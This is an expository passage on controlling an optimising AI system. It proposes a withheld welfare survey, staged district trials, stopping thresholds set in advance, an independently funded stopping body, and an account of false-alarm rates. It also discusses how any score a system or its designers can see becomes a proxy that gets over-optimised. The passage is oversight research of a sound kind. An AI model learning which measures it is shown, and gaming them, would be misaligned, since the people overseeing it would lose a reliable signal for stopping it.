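To find out whether people can stop optimisation in time, researchers would need a measure of welfare that nobody optimises. An independent body could collect it from interviews and medical records, including those of people who had moved away. It would withhold the results from the system and its designers, telling them only whether to continue or stop.

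Keeping the survey secret matters because choosing between systems is also a form of optimisation. If designers tried many versions and kept the one with the best survey result, the survey would become another proxy score, and the result would overstate that version's benefits because of the optimizer's curse.

In a trial, researchers could randomly assign districts to use the system or carry on as before. The districts with the system would start with very mild optimisation and increase it only after enough time for delayed harm to appear. Before the trial began, the researchers would publish how large a fall in welfare would end it, for the average resident and for the worst-off tenth. They would also name a body that had the power to stop the system and whose budget did not depend on the score.

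Researchers who check repeatedly for harm would have to allow for the added risk of false alarms. If the system has no effect, five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5 per cent threshold have about a 14 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but let real harm continue for longer, so the researchers would need to decide in advance which mistake was worse.

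At each level, the researchers could also use the results so far to predict where welfare would start to fall, as Gao and colleagues predicted the effect of choosing from 60,000 answers. If such predictions proved accurate across many districts, officials could stop before the turning point even if data arrived slowly. If welfare often fell without warning, they would have to take small steps and wait a long time after each one. A more capable system would need a new trial, because it might find plans that its predecessor could not.
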